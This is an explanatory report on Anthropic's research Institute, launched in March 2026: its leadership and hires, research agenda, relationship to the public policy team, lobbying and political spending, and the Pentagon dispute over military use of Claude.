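# The Anthropic Institute: its launch in March 2026 and its work since

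## What did Anthropic announce on March 11, 2026?

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company. Anthropic (2026) said the Institute's purpose is to tackle the biggest problems that powerful AI will create for society. The Institute's researchers study what AI models can do, how people use them and how they affect the economy, and they publish results. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it.

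An institute that belongs to a company depends on that company for money, data and the freedom to publish. Anthropic's unusual legal form helps explain why a business would set one up.

### Anthropic and its legal form

Anthropic was about five years old when it launched the Institute. It builds frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The company's founders believe they can lead on safety only if they also lead in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers. The plan has worked commercially. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

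Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In an ordinary corporation, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so the directors have good reason to put the stockholders' financial interests first. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh those interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

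In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being forced to accept such an offer.

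It is less clear how tightly the legal form binds anyone. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic writes that its status requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Three years earlier, it had said only that the law permits directors to strike that balance, without making them directly accountable to anyone except the stockholders. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A body like the Institute suits such a charter well, but the legal form does not oblige Anthropic to have one or to publish its researchers' findings.

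### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to try to fill the gap in accountability. The Trust has seats for five trustees. They hold no stock in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, and the company pays them only for their time and service. Anthropic's board picked the first five. The trustees now choose new members in consultation with the company, and each serves a one-year term.

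The trustees' main power comes from Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and a majority later, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. They may request information from the company, which can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

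Of the Trust's five original members, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving by July 2026. That month Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Shah and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. The roster supports this reading, since the first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, but none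 of the four in office in October 2026 came from AI safety research.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who filled each one before the stock-market listing. Common stockholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred stock elected one, and the Trust had the right to elect four.

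When Anthropic launched the Institute, the Trust's appointees did not yet form a majority of the board. They gained one later that spring, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost it in May, when Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, resigned. His seat was still vacant in early October, leaving three Trust appointees among six directors, with Dario Amodei holding the tie-breaking vote.

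The listing preserved the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board but gave the founders more power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide. That includes the election of every director the Trust does not choose. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. As of early October, the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check the exact terms.

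The Trust has no stated role in running the Institute. Trustees advise the board and management, while the Institute's job is to inform everyone else. The closest link between the two is Bernanke, who Anthropic says will advise on the company's economic research.

### What the announcement contained

Anthropic said in the announcement that improvements in AI are compounding, and predicted that the next two years would bring far more dramatic progress than the company's first five. If that is right, it argued, societies will soon have to deal with several large problems. How will powerful AI change jobs and economies? Which threats will it magnify or introduce, and how could it make societies more resilient? What "values" do AI systems express, and how can society help companies decide which values are appropriate? The quotation marks are Anthropic's, and "values" here means the priorities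 that show in a model's answers, whether or not the model holds values in the human sense.

The last question concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human direction. Anthropic did not define the term, but Gillespie (2026), in *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*, introduced an interview with Clark by describing it similarly, as the ability of AI to build itself without human input. The process is recursive because the successor could then build a better successor. This goes well beyond AI that helps researchers work faster, which Anthropic said its models had already begun to do. Anthropic treated recursive self-improvement as a possibility, and asked who in the world should know if it happened and how such systems should be governed. The first signs would probably appear inside an AI company, so the public would depend on someone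 there to report them.

Anthropic's goal for the Institute is to tell the world what the company learns about these questions while it builds frontier models, and to work with people outside the company on the risks.

For this purpose Anthropic merged and began to expand three research teams that it already had:

- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, above all in security.
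- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI and how it affects them.
- Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs, firms and the wider economy.

The Frontier Red Team had recently used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox's code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). In February, the Societal Impacts team had published a study of when and why workers let AI agents act without supervision. The Economic Research team was already producing the Economic Index, a recurring data series on the tasks people use Claude for.

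Anthropic gave no headcount, but The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports around 30 people and describes them as members of the three existing groups. The Institute was therefore largely a reorganization at first. The new parts were Clark's post as Head of Public Benefit, a few senior hires, and a small analytical staff, not yet recruited, that would combine the research and present it to the public.

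Anthropic also said it was preparing two new efforts, one on forecasting AI progress and the other on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. The announcement has little detail on either.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was expanding its separate public policy team and opening its first office in Washington. At the time, the company was suing the US government, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

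### Inside information and the "two-way street"

Anthropic gave a reason for doing this research inside the company: the Institute "has access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". It said the Institute will report candidly on what it learns.

The claim is plainly right for some subjects. Anthropic can study how people use Claude across a very large number of conversations. It can also observe how AI changes the work of its own staff, including building the next model. An outside researcher can test a released model or survey its users, but can see the company's internal records only if the company shares them.

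Inside information is less useful for other questions. A company's usage data can show that accountants give certain tasks to Claude, but a researcher also needs employment records from outside the company to learn whether accountants are losing their jobs. How courts should treat AI depends at least as much on legal argument as on data.

The advantage also shrinks when Anthropic shares its data with outside researchers. Its Societal Impacts team page links to a dataset for independent researchers, though the company selects what goes into it. Even researchers who can see everything may be unable to publish it, and the announcement sets no rule for who decides.

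Anthropic also said the Institute would be a "two-way street". It promised to engage with workers and industries that face displacement, and with communities that feel the change coming but do not know how to respond. What the Institute hears is supposed to influence what it researches and how the whole company acts.

The second half of that promise, changing what Anthropic does, is much more demanding than the first. Any research group can hold interviews and adjust its agenda. Changing what Anthropic does would mean letting a worry from, say, call center workers affect how the company designs or sells a product. Anthropic named no procedure for this, such as an advisory council or seats for workers, and did not commit to answering what people tell it.

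A week after the launch, Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 people described their hopes and fears about AI. All of them were Claude users, and people who choose to use a product do not represent those who fear losing their work to it well.

### What kind of body it is

As far as Anthropic's published documents show, the Institute is a unit of the company. They mention no separate legal entity, board or endowment. Clark holds an Anthropic title, and the teams remain part of Anthropic.

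Anthropic does create separate entities, such as the Trust. In October 2026 it also set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Subject to stockholders' approval, the Fund receives 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. This doesn't make the Fund independent of Anthropic, but it does give the Fund its own assets, which the Institute lacks.

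Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps work such as safety research in-house because it has both public benefit and commercial value, while the Fund is for things like large donations to nonprofits. The explanation does not mention the Institute, but the reasoning fits it. Research on what Claude can do and how people use it is useful both to the public and to Anthropic, which wants to improve and sell Claude. The Societal Impacts team says it uses its findings to improve Anthropic's models and products.

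Journalists described the Institute differently. The Decoder called it an "internal think tank", SiliconANGLE a "business unit", and Ekpotu (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, a "new research arm". "Think tank" suggests an organization with its own governance, and "internal" only partly corrects that. "Business unit" correctly implies that Anthropic owns the Institute but also suggests that it has products to sell. "Research arm" fits best because it conveys that the Institute does research and depends on Anthropic, though it leaves out the promised engagement with workers and communities.

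## Who leads the Institute, and whom has it hired?

Jack Clark leads the Institute. He was a technology journalist before he went into AI. Anthropic named three founding hires: Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist who had turned to law and politics, and the economists Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig.

### Jack Clark

Clark grew up in Brighton, England, and earned a degree in English literature and creative writing. He then reported on data centers and supercomputers for The Register, a British technology news site, and in 2014 moved to Bloomberg, where he became absorbed in AI. According to Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, he printed out many research papers and charted the progress they reported. Quite different abilities followed similar exponential curves. Clark concluded that AI was a general-purpose technology that would spread through the whole economy, as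 electricity had.

In 2016 Clark interviewed Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and asked on the spot how he could work there. OpenAI was less than a year old, and a former editor tried to talk him out of joining. Clark joined anyway and became its policy director. In December 2020 he, Dario Amodei and several colleagues announced that they were leaving, after growing disagreements with OpenAI's management about how open to be with its models. They then founded Anthropic, where Clark ran public policy for more than five years.

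Clark, a former reporter, still writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. In a biography from his years as policy chief, he put its readership at 70,000, and a later one, ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, puts it above 100,000. He was also a founding member of Stanford's AI Index, which collects data on the field's progress, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. This work is good preparation for running a body that has to explain technical findings to the public. The difference is that much of the Institute's reporting covers the conduct and products of his own company.

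Leading the Institute was the only duty Anthropic described for Clark's new post, Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took over his old job, so Clark no longer runs the team that argues for Anthropic's positions on legislation.

Clark told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that he had been considering such a role since November 2025, largely because of the "pace of AI progress". He realized he had spent more of his year on policy matters such as SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI companies, than on subjects he thought deserved his attention, including AI research and development. He also expected what Anthropic calls powerful AI to arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027. On that timetable, another year of mostly legislative work would have left him little time to study the technology before it arrived.

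Clark has a large financial stake in Anthropic. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) gives an estimate of $23.3 billion for his fortune after the stock-market listing. Clark has pledged 80% of his equity to charity, but he can revoke the pledge. Even if he keeps it, he will probably still own billions of dollars' worth of shares in the company his researchers study.

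Clark most likely still led the Institute in December 2026, though the evidence is a few months old. In late June, the American magazine Reason introduced him as the Institute's head. In September, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) included a photograph of him from April, with a caption that gave his title as head of public benefit.

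### Matt Botvinick and the work on law

Botvinick qualified as a doctor and a psychiatrist, took a doctorate in the neural basis of cognition, and taught at the University of Pennsylvania and Princeton. In 2016 he joined Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and rose to senior director of research. According to *Matthew Botvinick*, a biography published by the civic education group iCivics, he has more than 150 peer-reviewed articles on AI, neuroscience and related fields. He was also a fellow at Yale Law School before Anthropic hired him, and he still holds a fellowship there.

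His assignment at the Institute is AI and the rule of law, roughly the principle that governments and powerful people must act within laws that apply to everyone. At the launch Anthropic described this effort narrowly, as a study of how powerful AI would interact with the legal system. A later job advertisement, Anthropic's *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law*, is much broader. It asks how AI will affect constitutional democracy as a whole, including legislatures, elections and oversight bodies as well as courts, and it lists four kinds of work:

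- testing whether frontier models behave consistently with constitutional norms and due process;
- finding the places where AI puts new pressure on democratic institutions, and proposing remedies;
- mapping unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable for what an AI system does;
- looking for ways AI could help citizens, legislatures and courts.

The advertisement calls the first of these a "legal alignment" approach. Alignment is the work of deciding how AI systems should act and making sure they do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper that predates the Institute, argues that researchers have mostly overlooked law as a source of guidance on both problems. Legal systems have centuries of practice in writing rules for situations nobody foresaw and settling disputes about what the rules mean.

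In an evaluation of this kind, a tester might ask Claude to help a government agency cut off a family's benefits without warning or a chance to respond, then record whether Claude complies, refuses, or points out that the family may have a right to a hearing. Repeating the test with different agencies, laws and degrees of urgency would show how consistent the model is. The hard part is deciding which answer to score as correct, because constitutional norms differ between countries and judges within a country disagree about them. A company that sells the same model almost everywhere would have to decide whose norms to use.

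Botvinick's scientific training is useful for designing such tests, because cognitive scientists routinely infer how a mind works from how it responds to carefully varied situations. His published biography lists no law degree, however, and the advertisement was for someone with the expertise he lacks. Candidates needed an advanced degree in law, political science or a related field, or leadership experience in government.

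The Institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, includes a question that needs both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic asks which existing laws could apply to autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and suggests that the law on abandoned ships may be relevant to agents that run without human oversight. An abandoned ship can do damage when nobody controls it, and the law must decide who is responsible. An agent that keeps running after its user has forgotten about it raises the same problem, but more parties could be responsible: the user, the company that hosts the agent and the developer of the model.

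The agenda also includes a related technical question, which is whether an AI agent can be given a unique identity that it reliably discloses, much as a ship has a name and registration papers. Without one, a court might never find out whose agent it was. The agenda groups both questions with the work of the Societal Impacts team, so Botvinick's researchers will probably share this work with that team.

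The advertisement describes the law team as small but already at work, and iCivics says Botvinick leads Anthropic's work on the subject. Anthropic offered $295,000 to $345,000 a year for the post and later stopped taking applications, which may mean it found someone.

The team appears to have released little public work so far. The most substantial publication by a member is probably *AI and Political Freedom* (Botvinick, 2026), a book that Princeton University Press published on October 6. Botvinick connects AI to the decline of democratic institutions in three ways. If AI causes mass unemployment, more voters may be open to authoritarian appeals. If it contributes to security crises, governments may abuse their emergency powers. And if intelligence agencies rely on it, politicians may find it easier to turn surveillance on their opponents. He proposes strengthening existing institutions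 and, in time, giving citizens a larger part in governing.

The publisher presents the book as Botvinick's own work, not the Institute's. University presses usually take a year or so to publish a finished manuscript, and he had been at Anthropic for only about seven months, so he probably wrote most of it before he joined. The book is therefore a better guide to why Anthropic hired him than to what his team has found. It also covers general mechanisms that a scholar could describe from outside an AI company. The advertised tests of frontier models would make more use of the team's position, especially if Anthropic let the team examine models before their release.

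### Anton Korinek

Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, has taken leave to join the Economic Research team. He leads its work on how transformative AI could change "the very nature of economic activity". Transformative AI usually means AI that alters the economy as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

In June 2025 he joined a council of economists that advises Anthropic. His business school, UVA Darden (2025), reported that he took no pay for this so that he could stay independent as a researcher. He told the school that society was not ready for the widespread adoption of AI, and that he hoped to inform decision-makers about the economic consequences of what they were building. Less than a year later he joined Anthropic's staff, which presumably gave him much better access to the company's data but, by his own earlier standard, made him less independent.

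Most studies of AI and work look at which tasks in today's jobs AI can do. This is sensible when AI changes some tasks and leaves the rest of the economy much as it was. It is less helpful if AI can eventually do most kinds of work, because wages, prices and the reasons for having firms could then all change together. Economists study such cases with models of the whole economy, in which a change in one market affects the others.

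This matters, for example, to the question on the Institute's agenda of how a society could spread the gains from AI more broadly. Most households live mainly on wages. An employer who can get a job done by AI for $5 an hour has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. As AI gets cheaper and more capable, pay could therefore fall in every occupation where AI is a close substitute for people, even while the economy grows richer. More of the income would go to whoever owns the chips, data centers and models.

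The agenda mentions two responses, redistribution and predistribution. Redistribution taxes the winners and pays the losers afterwards. Predistribution changes who earns the income, for instance by giving everyone a stake in the companies that own the machines. Which works better depends on how fast wages fall and how easily capital can move to avoid taxes. Usage data from Claude cannot settle either point, so Korinek's training matters more here than his access to that data.

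### Zoë Hitzig

Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, where she studied AI's social and economic effects and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig accepted advertising in principle, acknowledging that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in revenue. She worried about the medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs that users had already confided to ChatGPT, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she argued that basing advertising on that archive would create a serious risk of manipulation,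 and that she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about it. The title of her essay compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's.

Hitzig also denied that the only choice was between advertisements and a product that many people could not afford. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* quotes her as saying that the real question was whether companies could design structures that avoid both excluding people and "potentially manipulating them as consumers". Her job at the Institute is close to that question of how a company's way of making money affects what it builds. Anthropic hired her to connect its economic research to the training and development of its models.

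Economics is useful here because a developer has limited computing power and staff time, and must decide which skills to emphasize in training. Businesses pay well for coding tools, so a developer that follows revenue will put a lot of effort into coding. But much of the benefit of a new drug goes to patients who will never pay an AI company anything. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality, and markets tend to underinvest in things that produce one.

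In its agenda, the Institute names drug discovery and materials science as fields where this happens, and asks whether developers can improve models in ways that serve such social needs. To answer that question, someone like Hitzig would first have to estimate how much an improvement would be worth to society and how much of that value Anthropic could earn. If the gap is large, the company could choose to train for the skill anyway, or look for a government or charity to pay for it.

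Hitzig's assignment could test Anthropic's promise that the Institute will influence how the company acts. The Institute can publish most of its findings without anyone at Anthropic changing a product, but hers would be of little use unless the people who train Claude took them into account.

### Growth since the launch

Clark told Field that he expected the staff to double every year for the foreseeable future. At that rate, a staff of about 30 would grow to about 60 by March 2027 and 120 a year later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Institute is growing that fast, because its page on Anthropic's website describes four areas of research but lists no staff.

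A larger staff will also need more computing power to run experiments on large models. Clark said that Anthropic sets aside resources for pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a frontier model, and divides the rest week by week according to "what seems most important". The Institute has no guaranteed share, so its researchers compete with commercial projects when computing power is short. Clark did not expect this to cause conflicts.

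The most prominent later recruit is Charles "Chad" Jones, an economist on leave from Stanford's business school. Jones also co-leads a US Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, one of five task forces set up under the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh. The group's other leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business, according to SIEPR, the Stanford research institute where Jones is a senior fellow. The appointment gives an Institute economist a direct way to inform the central bank about AI. It also means all three leaders of a group advising on AI's economic effects have ties to companies that build or invest in AI.

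Jones and Korinek are part of a wider movement of academics into AI companies. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* lists the attractions as data and computing power that universities cannot match, better pay, and possibly stock options. Both men had published research on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI before they joined Anthropic. They are on leave from their universities and can return, which should make it easier for them to leave the company if it ever tried to suppress their work, though any stock options would make leaving harder.

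In March, Anthropic also planned a small analytical staff and a forecasting team. It began advertising for the analytical staff at the launch, but it is unclear how many people it has hired. It is even less clear whether the forecasting team exists. The May agenda includes questions that such a team would work on, such as how to measure the overall speed of AI research and which measurements would give early warning of recursive self-improvement. The agenda doesn't mention a forecasting team, but it also omits Botvinick's team, which does exist, so the omission doesn't show that there is no forecasting team.

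The Institute also adds researchers through the Anthropic Fellows scheme. People from outside the company can apply for four months of funded work on one or more of the agenda's questions, with a member of the Institute's staff as mentor. This lets the Institute try out new subjects and new people without hiring permanently. Four months is long enough to analyze an existing dataset or run a set of tests on a model, but too short to follow workers through a change of career or see how a court handles its first case about a runaway agent.

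## How does the Institute differ from Anthropic's public policy team?

The Institute studies how AI is developing and publishes its findings, while Anthropic's Public Policy team tries to persuade governments to adopt positions the company already holds. Anthropic drew this distinction in the March announcement, saying that Public Policy covers areas where the company has "defined priorities and perspectives".

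Anthropic's job advertisements reflect the division. For Botvinick's team at the Institute, the company wanted someone to test models and map unsettled legal questions. *External Affairs, US Federal* advertises a job in Washington building advocacy campaigns and relationships with House Democrats.

### What the policy team argues for

Anthropic named five priorities for the team in March. It didn't explain them, but their general meaning is clear enough:

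- Model safety and transparency means rules that make developers test frontier models for dangers and disclose how they deal with them. California's SB 53 is a law of this kind.
- Energy ratepayer protections would keep the cost of powering data centers off other customers' electricity bills.
- Infrastructure investment means building the data centers and power supply that AI needs.
- Export controls are limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, above all to China.
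- Democratic leadership in AI means keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in the technology.

A spokesperson added a "clear" federal framework for regulating AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

In practice, the company lobbies on more than this. Anthropic's federally required *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June also covers children's online safety, AI in health care and defense procurement. The procurement entry includes the company's supply-chain risk label and its acceptable use policy, the two main issues in its dispute with the Defense Department, so the company's lobbyists also defend its business.

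Lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed with officials, but not whether it was for or against them. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on two export control bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. It publicly supports controls on advanced chips, so it presumably favored at least the general aim of both.

In the last quarter of 2025, while Clark still ran Anthropic's policy team, the company clashed with the Trump administration over the administration's approach to AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

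*Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign an open letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, urged the US government not to restrict these models.

### Sarah Heck and the Washington office

Sarah Heck, the Head of Public Policy, reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Heck led policy on global entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the White House National Security Council. She later became head of entrepreneurship at Stripe, a financial technology company, and then joined Anthropic as Head of External Affairs.

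Heck worked in the White House under Barack Obama, which mattered to some people in Washington. The Information reported that Anthropic had annoyed Trump administration officials working on AI by hiring several people who had worked for Joe Biden. The company then planned to hire a Republican but promoted Heck instead. It is unclear whether this was her promotion in March or an earlier one.

Anthropic's lobbyists come from both parties. Benjamin Merkel was Biden's liaison to the Senate. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a Republican House member, according to Legilist, a website that compiles lobbying records.

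In March Anthropic planned to triple the policy team and open a permanent Washington office that spring. The office was meant to help it build long-term relationships with policymakers and think tanks. Anthropic called the office its first in the city, but it already had staff there. Six months earlier, Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) had reported that these staff had outgrown a coworking space, and that Anthropic intended to double their number and open an official office in 2026. They would work on products and on trust and safety as well as policy, so the office was probably never meant only for lobbyists.

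Anthropic does not appear to have announced when the office opened or how many people work there. It also hasn't given a headcount for the policy team, so outsiders cannot check whether the team tripled. Its lobbying reports list seven in-house lobbyists for the first quarter of 2026, three of them new, and the same seven for the second. The number of registered lobbyists grew around the time of the launch but didn't triple. Most policy staff at a company like this don't have to register, so the count is only a partial measure of the team's growth.

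The team's presence abroad is even less clear. Anthropic said in March that its "global policy footprint" was expanding quickly, but it did not name any countries or offices.

### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025 and $100,000 the year before that. Its spending rose to $1.97 million in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic spent about $3.5 million in those six months, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

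That is a lot for an AI developer but not for a large technology company. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter and Nvidia $1.25 million. Meta spent $5.99 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Part of Anthropic's increase probably came from its troubles with the government. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and forced it into urgent negotiations. Anthropic listed only Congress and the White House as offices it contacted in its first-quarter report, and added the Commerce and Treasury Departments in its second-quarter report.

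Third-quarter spending is harder to determine. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined lobbying spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' individual figures for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO must have counted differently, perhaps by adding fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Anthropic hired three such firms in late 2025 and three more in 2026, according to an article on the website of Mehlman Consulting, itself a lobbying firm. One of the newer firms, Ballard Partners, has ties to Trump.

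These figures exclude lobbying of state governments. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

Anthropic has put far more money into elections than into lobbying. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) reported for the New York Post that the company gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The second donation, of $20 million, came in late July. Earle describes the group as a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. The two donations were about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

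Public First Action had spent little of the money by September, though it gave $3 million to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who lost to another Democrat. Leading the Future, a political group linked to OpenAI, had campaigned against Bores, so the race was partly a contest between AI companies.

Two other sources of political money are easy to confuse with the company's own. In April Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties. Anthropic employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law caps each person's contribution at $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*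 (2026).

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hold back competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, made this argument to Earle. It fits some of the company's positions better than others. Restrictions on open-weight models would hurt rivals that give their models away but barely affect Anthropic, which keeps its own models' weights private. Transparency rules for frontier developers are a weaker example because Anthropic would have to obey them too, though the rules could still favor Anthropic over a smaller company that can't afford the paperwork.

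### How separate are the two in practice?

The Institute's work overlaps most clearly with the policy team's on recursive self-improvement. In 2026 Anthropic published evidence that AI was speeding up its own research, and Clark, the Institute's head, discussed it with a reporter for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. In the same interview, he said the company wanted lawmakers "in the loop" before they began hearing about the subject from others. Anthropic planned to raise it with Congress in the following months.

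This isn't necessarily improper, since lawmakers are an obvious audience for news that AI may soon build its own successors. A briefing becomes lobbying when the people giving it also ask for something. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's people did, because lobbying reports list subjects and bills but not what anyone said about them.

Clark's message has also changed little since he became head of the Institute. In September 2025, as policy chief, he told Axios that the hardest thing to get across in Washington was how quickly AI would advance. At the Institute he was still telling people that progress would speed up, but he now has a research staff to gather the evidence.

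Both teams also deal with jobs. Jobs are not among the five priorities that Anthropic gave the policy team, but the company's lobbyists discussed the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the first quarter, and three bills on AI and the workforce in the second. One of those bills, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, deals with reporting AI's effects on jobs.

The Institute's economists have an interest in both, because Claude's usage data cannot show who is losing their job. If Anthropic lobbied for better statistics, its researchers would benefit, as would other economists who study job losses. It is unclear from the reports whether the Economic Research team asked for any of this.

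A newer program deliberately combines the two kinds of work. In October, Anthropic announced a "presidential engagement" effort to advise candidates of both parties before the 2028 election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). The company wants candidates to understand "the technology and the case for governing it well". Explaining the technology is close to the Institute's job, while making the case for governing it is the policy team's. A candidate who hears both from the same company may not notice when explanation turns into advocacy.

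Lobbying law does little to distinguish the Institute from the public policy team. Research counts as lobbying only if the people doing it intend, at the time, to use it in contacts with officials. So an Institute study written for the public doesn't count toward Anthropic's reported lobbying spending, even if a lobbyist takes it to a senator's office the next day. The published totals could leave out much of what the company spends on evidence that supports its policy positions.

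Clark is not among the seven lobbyists named in either report, but this is weak evidence of how much policy work he still does, because a company has to list only employees who contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying. Heck, who runs the policy team, is not listed in either report.

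## How did the Pentagon dispute bear on the launch?

Anthropic announced the Institute two days after suing the US government for blacklisting the company. It probably planned the Institute before the blacklisting, though the main evidence is Clark's own account. The dispute was about who decides how the military may use Claude, and it was still before the courts in late 2026.

### The two refusals

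US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

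In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei had a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection. His objection to surveillance was that Congress wrote the existing laws before AI changed what surveillance can do. For example, an agency may be able to obtain scattered records about a person legally, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to follow the law would not prevent this.

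In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about whether a supplier could set limits on the military than about what the military would do. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, a requirement that a military planner would understandably find unacceptable.

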